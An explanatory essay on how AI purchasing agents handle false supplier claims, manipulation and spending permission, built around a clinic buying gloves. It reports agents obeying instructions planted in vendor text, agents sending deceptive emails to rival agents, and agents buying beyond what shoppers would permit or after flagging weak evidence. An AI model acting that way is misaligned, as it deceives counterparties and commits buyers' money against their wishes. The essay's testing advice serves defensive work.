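*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how little profit careful checking can add. The simulation, also from Alibaba, gives an agent $80,000 to run a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. Some of the 831 suppliers exaggerate product quality or promise faster delivery than they can manage, and the agent finds out only after ordering. Fifteen models ran the simulation ten times each. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of the runs lost money.

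To find out which skills mattered, Pan and colleagues changed one part of a scripted strategy at a time. Choosing products on evidence of demand, instead of buying only the cheapest, added $63,600 to final wealth. Pricing to cover all costs added $50,300 compared with extreme markups. Checking market rumours before investing, instead of believing all of them, added only $6,600. An agent could therefore believe every rumour and more than make up for it with good pricing. The rumours concerned demand and other market events, not suppliers, but the same general point applies to claims about suppliers.

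Overall rankings do not transfer well between the two simulations either. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

An average across runs can be as misleading as profit. Qwen3.7-Max sent an average of 9.85% of its order spending to fraudulent suppliers, but its published averages are possible only if four of the five runs had no fraudulent orders. A buyer who watched any one of those four would have thought the screening perfect. In the remaining run, the agent placed 44 orders with one fraudulent supplier and paid it about ¥337,000, roughly half of that run's order spending.

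Averages matter less to the clinic than to a retailer, because the clinic can't make up for a bad batch of gloves by saving money on paper towels. It needs to know how often the agent would accept a vendor whose gloves fail the standard, and it can't learn that from the agent's total savings or average performance across all purchases.

### When one page contradicts the records

An agent can also find the evidence against a false claim and still repeat the claim. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test devised by researchers at two universities in Hong Kong and one in mainland China, contains 100 questions that an agent must answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. One question asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. No genuine document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a list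 of supplier codes with certificate expiry dates and arrival times. Together these identify Brindle Components, as does a separate set of payment and gate records.

The researchers then added one false document for each question and ran the test again. For the supplier question, they added a short review in a trade publication saying that a different company, Orison Fabrication, had met both conditions. All the genuine records remained available.

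| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, got only 13% right to begin with, so its smaller drop says little about its resistance to false claims.

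In all 100 GPT-5.4 runs that the researchers examined, the agent retrieved both the false document and at least one genuine record, so the false documents did not work by hiding the true ones. But the agent made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of the relevant records in 16 runs instead of 45. It often seems to have stopped once it had something that looked like an answer.

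A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how quickly early stopping adds up. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to disprove a false claim, and that before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the claim. The chance that it ends up giving the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If s is 20% and the agent needs five more searches, that chance is about 67%. Allowing the agent more searches makes no difference, because it stops before reaching its current limit.

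Stopping early does not explain every failure. In another supplier question, GPT-5.4 found records showing that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. It also found everything it needed to identify the right supplier, Palisade Coatings. It still answered Rook Machining after nine searches, four more than it had needed when the false document was absent.

Instructions helped to varying degrees. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify its answer against the evidence, it got 28 questions right instead of 12. When they warned it that summaries might be wrong and told it to check them against individual records, it got 67 right. However, that warning described exactly the kind of false document they had planted, and a buyer will rarely know in advance what form a false claim will take. The false claim's apparent source also made some difference.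 GPT-5.4 gave up 84% of its correct answers when the claim appeared in a trade review and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit report had no more effect than presenting it as a trade review.

GPT-5.4 did best when it did not have to search. It answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly when it was given the false document and all the genuine records at once. This suggests that the clinic should have software collect the register entry, the certificate and the manufacturer's reply before the agent compares them.

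*DRNOISE* is a deliberately hard test, because the false answer is stated in one clear sentence while the true one has to be pieced together. When the researchers replaced some of the genuine records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right. A certificate in a public register is more like that report, so agents may be better at checking the clinic's gloves than the main results suggest. They would probably be worse at judging whether a vendor usually delivers on time, because that evidence is scattered across many records.

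### When another agent makes the claim

A vendor's agent may make false claims in its messages as well as in its sales pitches. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. The emails came from 20 simulated years and 13 models. Agents could see one another's prices and stock, and send one another goods and money. Their instructions told them to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

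Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate prices. False factual claims were the most common. A language model did the first classification, and ordinary code then compared claims about prices, stock and past actions with the simulation's log. Repeating the whole procedure with two models from other companies gave a similar amount and mix of misaligned email.

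In 74.7% of cases, an agent sent at least one misaligned email during its simulated year. An agent's odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. Models that ran more profitable businesses were neither more nor less honest than the others.

These agents were rivals, and a vendor who hopes for repeat orders has more reason to be truthful, so the 12.6% may not apply to ordinary suppliers. The link with low stock is still worrying for buyers, because a vendor's claims about availability matter most when it is running short. An agent should treat a message from another agent as a claim like any other. If a vendor's agent writes that it has issued a refund, the buyer's agent can check the buyer's account for the money.

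### Persuasion, speed and position

An agent's choice can be influenced by things unrelated to the product. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and home-improvement firms. Some businesses tried to attract customers with fake credentials, claims of popularity, warnings about competitors, or text containing instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models sent every payment to the dishonest businesses when their text contained such instructions. Fake credentials and claims of popularity also increased what the two small models paid these businesses.

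Agents can favour a vendor for irrelevant reasons even when every vendor is honest. All the models in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A buyer can remove much of this advantage by setting a deadline for quotations and having the agent compare them only after it has passed.

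A product's position on the page also affects whether agents choose it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using a mock online shop called ACES. They asked agents to buy an everyday product and randomly varied each offer's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Because positions were random, better products were no more likely to appear at the top, so any preference for the top came from the agent. All the models they first tested favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. Agents also tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed.

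In later experiments with ACES, newer models were better at simple tasks in which one product was clearly the best, but strong position effects remained, even when agents received the offers as plain text instead of a web page. The preferred positions also changed between versions of a model, so a buyer cannot measure the effect once and correct for it permanently. An update to the model could change which vendor wins even if the offers stayed the same.

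### Tests that a buyer can run

A buyer can test for all these weaknesses without building a simulated economy. The clinic could prepare a few realistic purchases, block the agent from paying, and see which vendors it recommends.

The simplest test is to change the order of the options. Suppose the clinic gives the agent five similar glove offers 20 times, shuffling them each time. If position doesn't matter, the agent should pick the top offer about four times. It would pick the top offer ten or more times by chance in only about one test in 400. The offers should be close in quality and price, because an agent that always finds an obvious bargain may still let position decide between two reasonable vendors. The clinic should also repeat the request several times without shuffling, to see how much the agent's choice varies when the order stays the same.

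Running the same purchase with a different model can reveal a choice that depends on one model's quirks. If the two models disagree, a person should look at the reasons they give. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may have read the same misleading page. The four models in *DRNOISE* would often have agreed on the false answer.

The clinic can test the agent's screening directly by adding an invented vendor that the agent should reject. This vendor might offer the lowest price and supply a certificate whose number isn't in the issuer's register. Without the low price, the agent might reject the vendor for being expensive and never look at the certificate. The clinic should also include a cheap vendor with a valid certificate, because an agent that rejects every bargain would otherwise pass the test without checking anything. The clinic should keep the invented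 documents in a private test folder, where they can't mislead anybody else's agent.

A few successes prove little about an agent's reliability. If an agent rejects the bad vendor in all five of five independent trials, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 45%. After 20 trials without a mistake, that limit falls to 14%, and after 59 it falls below 5%. Qwen3.7-Max would have passed four such trials before giving half its money to a fraudulent supplier in the fifth. Software can run 59 trials overnight, and the clinic can vary the fault between trials by using an expired certificate, a certificate for a different product or a company name with one letter changed.

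Testing how the agent checks a vendor's claims before purchase does not show whether it notices problems afterwards. To test this, the clinic could give the agent an order for 200 boxes and a delivery note for 180, then ask it to reorder from the same vendor. The clinic could also run the same purchase with and without one false page about a vendor, as in *DRNOISE*, and count how often the recommendation changes. In each test, it should record whether the agent opened the register or compared the quantities, because an agent that rejects a bad vendor by luck, without checking, may well accept the next one.

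## When an agent may buy without asking

Tests can show the clinic roughly how often its agent picks the wrong vendor, but not which purchases the agent should complete alone. That depends on the buyer's permission, which is the furthest step the buyer would let the agent take on a given purchase without asking. An agent overreaches when it commits the buyer beyond that step.

Permission to buy is different from preference (whether the item suits the buyer) and technical access (whether the agent holds a card or token that will work). Suppose a shopper who has often complained about narrow shoes asks an agent for new sneakers. The agent finds a pair in the shopper's style at half price and has a card on file that would pay for it, but the page has no size information and the sale is final. Many people would want to be asked first, because the shoes may not fit and the shop won't take them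 back. If the shop offered free returns, some of them would let the agent go ahead.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a study from the Japanese company ZOZO's research group, bases its experiments on this distinction. Payment systems mostly deal with technical access. A signed payment authorisation does not establish that the customer would have approved the purchase if fully informed (*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*, 2026).

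A company may also reduce an agent's spending authority while the agent is working. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. It corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. A second check immediately before the agent committed to the deal would have prevented the purchase.

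### When a question is worth asking

Every question costs the buyer some time, so an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to save more than that. A simple rule is to ask when

p × c × L > k,

where p is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, c is the chance that the buyer would catch the mistake if asked, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that 2% of purchases are mistakes, buyers catch 70% of them, and an interruption costs $2. For a $300 item that the buyer cannot return, asking saves an average of

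0.02 × 0.70 × $300 = $4.20,

so the agent should ask. If the buyer could send the same item back for $15, asking would save only $0.21, and the agent should buy. With these numbers, a question pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $143. A $300 coat with cheap returns is therefore a smaller risk than a $150 coat on final sale.

Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected saving from an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to papers from 1956 and 1966 and treats an agent's decision to ask as a special case of it.

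The 70% figure is roughly right for mistakes that are easy to see. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of participants had to approve or refuse everything a simulated assistant did. They refused two purchases they hadn't requested, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, about two-thirds of the time.

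The clinic's manager would do much worse with the gloves. If the certificate belongs to another product but the screen shows "Meets standard: yes", the manager has almost no chance of catching the mistake. With c close to zero, under the rule, the agent would never ask, however dangerous the gloves might be. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no information value if the answer cannot change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its next actions. The agent should still ask, but its question should show the certificate number beside the entry in the issuer's register so that the manager can compare them.

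The cost of an interruption is also uncertain. Participants in another of Yan's groups took about nine seconds to answer each prompt. At $30 an hour, that time costs 7.5 cents, so asking is worthwhile even for the $15 return. But those participants were already watching the assistant, and a nurse who has to leave a patient to answer loses far more than nine seconds.

### Repeated mistakes, delays and competing questions

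The rule considers one purchase at a time, whereas agents often repeat their mistakes, like those in Alibaba's simulation that kept reordering from fraudulent suppliers. Suppose the $15 mistake would recur in every monthly order for a year before anyone noticed. One question at the start could then prevent a loss of $180, and it would save

0.02 × 0.70 × $180 = $2.52

on average, which is more than the $2 interruption. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, includes a suitable control, which requires a person to review an agent's first payment under a new spending policy.

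Repetition matters even more to a large organisation. A company that makes 10,000 small purchases a year, with a 2% chance of losing $15 on each, can expect to lose $3,000 a year, yet under the rule its agent would never ask. The company could find mistakes that share a cause, such as an agent ordering ten packs instead of one pack of ten, by reviewing a random sample of completed purchases, which would take less work than approving every purchase.

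Asking and buying are not the only options. The agent looking at the sneakers could try to find the manufacturer's size chart, or look up the shopper's previous orders. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice with a purchasing manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. A missing specification may be somewhere in the company's old orders, or only the manager may know it. If r is the chance that it is in the records and s is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after n failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

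r · s · (1 − s)ⁿ / [1 − r + r · (1 − s)ⁿ].

Suppose there is a 60% chance that what the agent is looking for exists, and a 50% chance that any one search finds it if it does. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after three failures, 8%, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask a person.

Wang and colleagues also separate the costs of interrupting the manager, answering and waiting. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But several agents may be waiting for the same manager, and an unnecessary question about paper towels can delay an urgent one about gloves. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that considers each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method,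 which estimates how much each pair of tasks delay each other, averaged 18% to 31% lower costs than three common rules in 864 artificial cases. The method treats the manager's answers as always correct, so the results are better evidence about when to ask than about how much asking helps.

Asking early also saves time, because a wrong assumption is quicker to correct before the agent has built a lot of work on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirmation points during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In the sneaker example, this suggests that the agent should ask about width before it compares 40 pairs.

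### How far people would let an agent go

Buyers may not calculate an expected loss when they decide what an agent may buy without asking. Shimizu and colleagues asked people directly how much an agent should do on its own in 270 invented purchases. The researchers based the clothing cases on ten Amazon customers whose reviews repeatedly raised one concern, such as fit, and the hotel cases on concerns in Booking.com reviews.

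Each set of cases began with one in which everything favoured buying. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information resolved the concern, the price was normal, and the item was returnable and in stock. Shimizu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time: they removed the relevant product information, made the reviews conflict, made the sale final, changed the price, or warned that stock was low. Some cases combined two or more changes.

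Fifteen annotators imagined they were the shopper and chose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" for each case. One judged all 270 cases and the other 14 judged 60 each, giving 1,110 labels.

Even in the favourable cases, people did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers. In 33 of these they wanted the agent to confirm first, and in four they said not to buy. They allowed automatic booking of hotels in 50% of their answers and automatic purchase of clothes in 25%. They agreed most about final sales, which nearly everyone wanted to confirm, and least about prices and items that did not suit the shopper's taste.

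Sixteen models then handled the same kinds of cases, under standing instructions that ranged from asking whenever there was any doubt to buying without checking. The table shows how often, on average, the models held back from buying clothes.

| Unfavourable circumstance | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing or conflicting | 100% | 60% |
| Evidence missing and stock low | 100% | 58% |
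| Final sale | 92% | 17% |

A buyer who tells an agent not to bother checking may mean it, so in some of the purchases in the last column the agent was arguably just following instructions. But models responded very differently to the same instruction. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back on nearly all the purchases with weak evidence, while smaller models such as GPT-5-mini hardly ever did. The result for final sales is more troubling, because nearly all the annotators wanted to confirm those purchases, yet most models stopped holding back once the instruction became permissive.

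The models reported their assessment of the evidence along with each decision. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had flagged the evidence as missing or conflicting but bought the item anyway. Failure to notice weak evidence therefore explains only some of these purchases. Asking an agent to assess the evidence is of limited use unless something forces it to stop when it judges the evidence to be weak.

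Describing an item as a poor match for the shopper's taste had even less effect on the models, which still bought it 89% of the time. People were divided about these items, with 29% of their labels for automatic purchase, 47% for asking the shopper to confirm and 24% for rejecting the item.

The agents also rarely used the middle option, which was to ask for confirmation. In a later part of the study, when told not to contact the shopper unless necessary, they asked in 4% of cases, while people chose that option in 50%.

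These comparisons show a mismatch between the models and the annotators, but not how often agents would overreach with real customers. The annotators were role-playing with no money at stake, and most came from the researchers' professional and academic circles. They all gave the same answer in only 20% of cases, and their agreement score was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

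Two annotators co-wrote the paper. Both finished labelling before seeing any results, and excluding them changed the results little. The agents saw short, synthetic descriptions with the return terms and evidence labelled, whereas a real shop may put them on different pages. None of the models came from Anthropic or from the newer GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families.

### What a spending limit can prevent

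The sixteen models almost never exceeded the shopper's stated limit. They bought an otherwise suitable item priced 20% above it in only 0.4% of cases. Under neutral or permissive instructions, price hardly mattered below the limit, and models bought 91% to 99% of the items whether they cost 12% or 90% of it. A shopper who says "up to $100" may hope to pay $60, but the agent will apparently treat $90 as equally acceptable.

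Older, weaker models were less reliable even with explicit limits. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* describes research in which the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded a low budget in 20.2% of negotiations. Buyers' agents also revealed their budgets when sellers' agents asked, despite instructions not to. A payment system that enforces the limit independently of the agent prevents overspending, and an agent that never sees the limit cannot reveal it.

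Newer models also keep to budgets well when they spend real money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small amounts of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to buy data from simulated sellers. The models completed 304 of the 324 runs that mainly tested whether they could stay within a budget. But when sellers asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases.

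In one such task, the budget was $0.024. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when a seller requested another $0.001 for the same document, and the model paid. This brought its spending to $0.013, so a spending limit would not have prevented the payment. In the same position, Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document from a different seller for $0.010. The benchmark counted this as a success despite the higher price. These amounts are trivial, but the same mistake would matter with a $500 invoice.

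Of the 141 times a simulated seller cheated an agent, 112 involved a duplicate charge or a charge above the seller's listed price. Both are easy to check, and ordinary software can catch a duplicate by comparing each new charge with earlier receipts. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which provided the agents' access to the models, and they ran each task only once per model, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of which model to buy.

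An agent can also exceed a spending limit even when each purchase appears to comply with it. Manifund's *Delegated AI Payment Safety Benchmark*, a funding proposal, suggests that delivery and tax could push the real cost above the limit, a $1 trial could turn into a subscription, or an agent could split one purchase into several that each need no approval. These possibilities still need to be tested, but they show why a limit should apply to the final total and to future charges.

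Limits on total spending can catch purchases that are split up to stay under a per-purchase limit. *AESP* keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, and sets money aside as soon as it approves a payment. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could both be approved against the same remaining $100.

Approving one large purchase should not raise the agent's normal limit. In *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent with standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000 makes a $3,800 payment by itself, then proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. A manager and a second person must approve that payment. Even if they do, the same limits apply to the agent's next proposal.

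### A second model, learned limits and policy cards

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy a product whose page lacks a size chart. Shimizu and colleagues therefore tried adding a second, cheaper model, which saw only the shopper's concern and the product information, not the instruction to complete the purchase. If this model judged that the information did not resolve the concern, the agent had to ask the shopper to confirm.

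This stopped every purchase on weak evidence, for all sixteen models and under every instruction. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked about every purchase. It interrupted only 2% of purchases with full evidence. Relying on the agents' own assessments would have caught 60% of the weak cases and missed the rest, where the agents had rated weak evidence as adequate.

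The perfect result is partly due to the test's design. Shimizu and colleagues had deliberately removed the evidence or made it conflict, so the second model had a clear defect to find. It would probably miss a shop's false description of a narrow shoe as wide, since the evidence would look complete. The check also doesn't cover final sales, so the second model would approve the sneakers if they had a size chart but couldn't be returned.

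People differ too much for any single rule to suit everyone, so Shimizu and colleagues also tried to learn each annotator's limits. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers to estimate how much returns, price, evidence, urgency and taste mattered to them. When fitted to 30 to 40 answers, the model correctly predicted a median of 79% of that person's other answers about whether the agent could buy automatically. Models fitted to other people's answers were much less accurate.

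In a test that used all the annotators, and was fuller than the one behind the 79% figure, two versions of the method were right 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing each person's more common answer. When the version that was better at identifying permitted purchases classified a purchase as permitted, the person agreed about 65% of the time and would have wanted the agent to stop in the remaining third or so. That error rate might be acceptable for a $15 item that can be returned, but not for a $300 final sale.

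Learned limits also did not carry over from one kind of shopping to another. For the annotator who judged every case, a model trained on clothes or hotels predicted 83% to 91% of answers in the same category but only 31% to 32% in the other, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. A household that books two hotels a year may never give an agent enough answers about hotels to learn from.

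Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's learned limits into a short policy card, with rules such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and gave it to the agents. The table shows how often four of the models bought automatically when the person had withheld permission.

| Model | Without a policy card | With a policy card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
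| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by an average of 35 percentage points, but none stopped overreaching entirely. They also became too cautious at times, failing to make 36% of permitted purchases, up from 15%. Each card came from the person's answers to the same cases the agent then faced, so the experiment tested whether agents would follow a card but not whether the card would suit the person's next purchase.

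### Rules that people write for themselves

Yan tested having people write their own rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including booking a $35 airport ride and sending messages. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven, including the travel insurance and lounge pass, went beyond the goals.

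One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Average result | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
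|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people asked to approve each action, after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

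The 53.9% for the language model's group understates how well the model performed. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. The prompts did not mark these actions as going beyond the day's goals, so adding a sentence such as "You did not ask for this" might have helped more than another round of screening.

Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as "overreach", even if the participant read exactly what the assistant wanted to do and approved it. That is stricter than the definition of permission used here. Somebody who approved $12 travel insurance may have thought it a good idea. The assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it could phone the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them approved. Many real travellers would probably welcome that call too. The experiment shows that people with standing rules let an assistant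 do more than they had requested, but some of the difference may reflect generosity rather than carelessness.

The study does not show why the rule-writers approved more. Yan suggests that repeated prompts might tire people in longer use, a common problem in approval systems. But the simulated day took only a couple of minutes, and the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything. They may have felt that their rules already dealt with the danger. No real money was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment ended, though the results were similar without them.

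The categories were also too broad to be much use. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. Yan suggests letting users turn repeated decisions into narrower rules. For example, an agent could message one regular recipient without asking but still ask before messaging someone new. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel before the agent acts.

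### Choosing between rules, learned limits and approval

No experiment has yet compared fixed rules, learned limits and case-by-case approval on the same purchases. Shimizu and colleagues measured whether models followed policy cards, while Yan measured what people allowed, so the improvement from policy cards does not show that they would work better than approval of each purchase. Requiring approval for each action worked best in Yan's study, but participants still allowed about 40% of the actions they had not requested.

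Fixed rules make sense where software can check the condition without judgement. A payment system can enforce a spending limit, detect a duplicate invoice and block payment to an unfamiliar vendor. It can also block a non-returnable purchase if the return terms are available as data. The rules should be specific, because a rule as broad as "ask before spending money" leaves every purchasing decision to the buyer.

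Learned limits are better suited to matters of taste and tolerance, such as how large a discount looks suspicious. But about a third of the automatic purchases they allow go beyond what the person would permit, so it would be safer at first to use them only to add questions. If the buyer keeps approving the same kind of purchase, the agent could propose a narrower rule for the buyer to accept or reject. Buyers should be able to withdraw a rule they have accepted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had given, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

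Those commercial agents tended to offer only automated AI safeguards as an alternative to constant requests for permission. For payments, some companies have chosen to have the agent ask first. When Google announced its Gemini Spark agent in May, it promised that the agent would not spend money automatically (Brown, 2026, *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*). Asking first is sensible while agents still buy items even after marking the evidence they need as missing, but it gives up much of the convenience for low-risk purchases.

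The clinic could start with repeat orders. Its agent could reorder the same gloves from the same vendor without asking if the register still listed the certificate, the vendor accepted returns, and the price and monthly total were within their limits. If any condition failed, the agent would show the manager which one and the evidence. A new vendor would always need approval, even if its gloves were cheaper and seemed ideal.

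## What makes human approval meaningful

Requiring the clinic's manager to approve every new vendor protects the clinic only if the manager has the information, skill, time and power to stop a bad purchase. Taking these away one at a time shows what each contributes.

### Four conditions

The original glove screen shows "Meets standard: yes" with no supporting information, so even an experienced manager with plenty of time could only guess what that was based on.

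Suppose the screen shows the certificate beside the register entry, and both list a standard for household gloves. A nurse might notice at once that this is the wrong standard, but the manager, who has never bought gloves before, sees that the records match and approves the order.

Even an experienced manager may not have time to review each request properly. If 40 requests arrive at the end of the day, the manager will probably check the totals and addresses, which takes seconds, and skip the certificates. A vendor can create the same pressure with an offer that expires in ten minutes. In Alibaba's simulation, some suppliers invented deadlines.

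The manager may also find the problem but be unable to act on it. The agent might already have paid, or the screen might have no button except "Approve". The manager can also hardly refuse if the clinic will run out of gloves tomorrow and no other supplier can deliver by then. The agent should therefore ask for approval while there is still time to buy elsewhere.

Because the manager needs all four, weaknesses add up quickly. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the manager stops a bad purchase is

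0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.

Perfect information would raise that chance to only 51%. If any one condition never holds, the chance is zero, no matter how good the rest of the screen is.

### What EU law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements similar to most of these conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The clinic's manager, for instance, would need to know that the agent sometimes mistakes a dispatch date for an arrival date, and would need a way to stop it before it pays.

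Article 14 mainly concerns how companies design AI systems. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on either article's list, although "support" could reasonably include it.

None of this applies to the clinic's agent just because it buys things. The *Annex III* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, credit, policing and essential services, but not ordinary purchasing. An agent that chose between individual freelancers might come closer, because the list includes AI that recruits or selects people for work. A second high-risk group is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Buying medical gloves doesn't put an agent in that group, because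 the agent isn't part of the gloves.

The duties have also been delayed. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The clinic doesn't have to follow Article 14 for purchasing, but the article is a useful description of good oversight.

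### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A manager with this bias may read the whole screen and still accept a doubtful certificate because the agent accepted it. Approval fatigue, by contrast, sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

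Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Cutting the number of requests should reduce fatigue, but a manager who sees one request a week can still trust the agent too much. A warning about bias won't help much if the screen gives the manager nothing to check. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

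Some of the clearest evidence on fatigue comes from agents that handle computer files rather than purchases. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request did not show what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

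A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. Their evidence cannot show how common this is, because people rarely write public reports about approvals that went well, but it does show how the problem arises. A user who faces hundreds of requests they can't judge loses little protection by turning the requests off.

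Some products offer an "always allow" button instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this reduces fatigue while quietly widening what the agent may do. An agent should also be careful about learning from a long run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Thirty approvals in a row from the clinic's manager are a poor reason to stop asking unless somebody knows that the manager read the orders.

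People may not notice that their oversight has weakened. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three permission systems, including the one in which they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions put to them.

### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after a purchase. Approving each purchase can prevent a bad commitment but interrupts the person, so the rule for when to ask is a trade-off between preventing bad commitments and avoiding interruptions. Watching the agent live lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds a shortlist on it, but can take as long as the agent does. Reviewing a sample of completed purchases takes less time, but happens after the money has been spent.

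Software can make later review more powerful by delaying when an agent's actions become final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. A purchasing agent could similarly fill baskets all day and leave them for one unhurried review at four o'clock. This would work better for the clinic's gloves than for a flight whose price may change by the afternoon.

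### Watching an agent work

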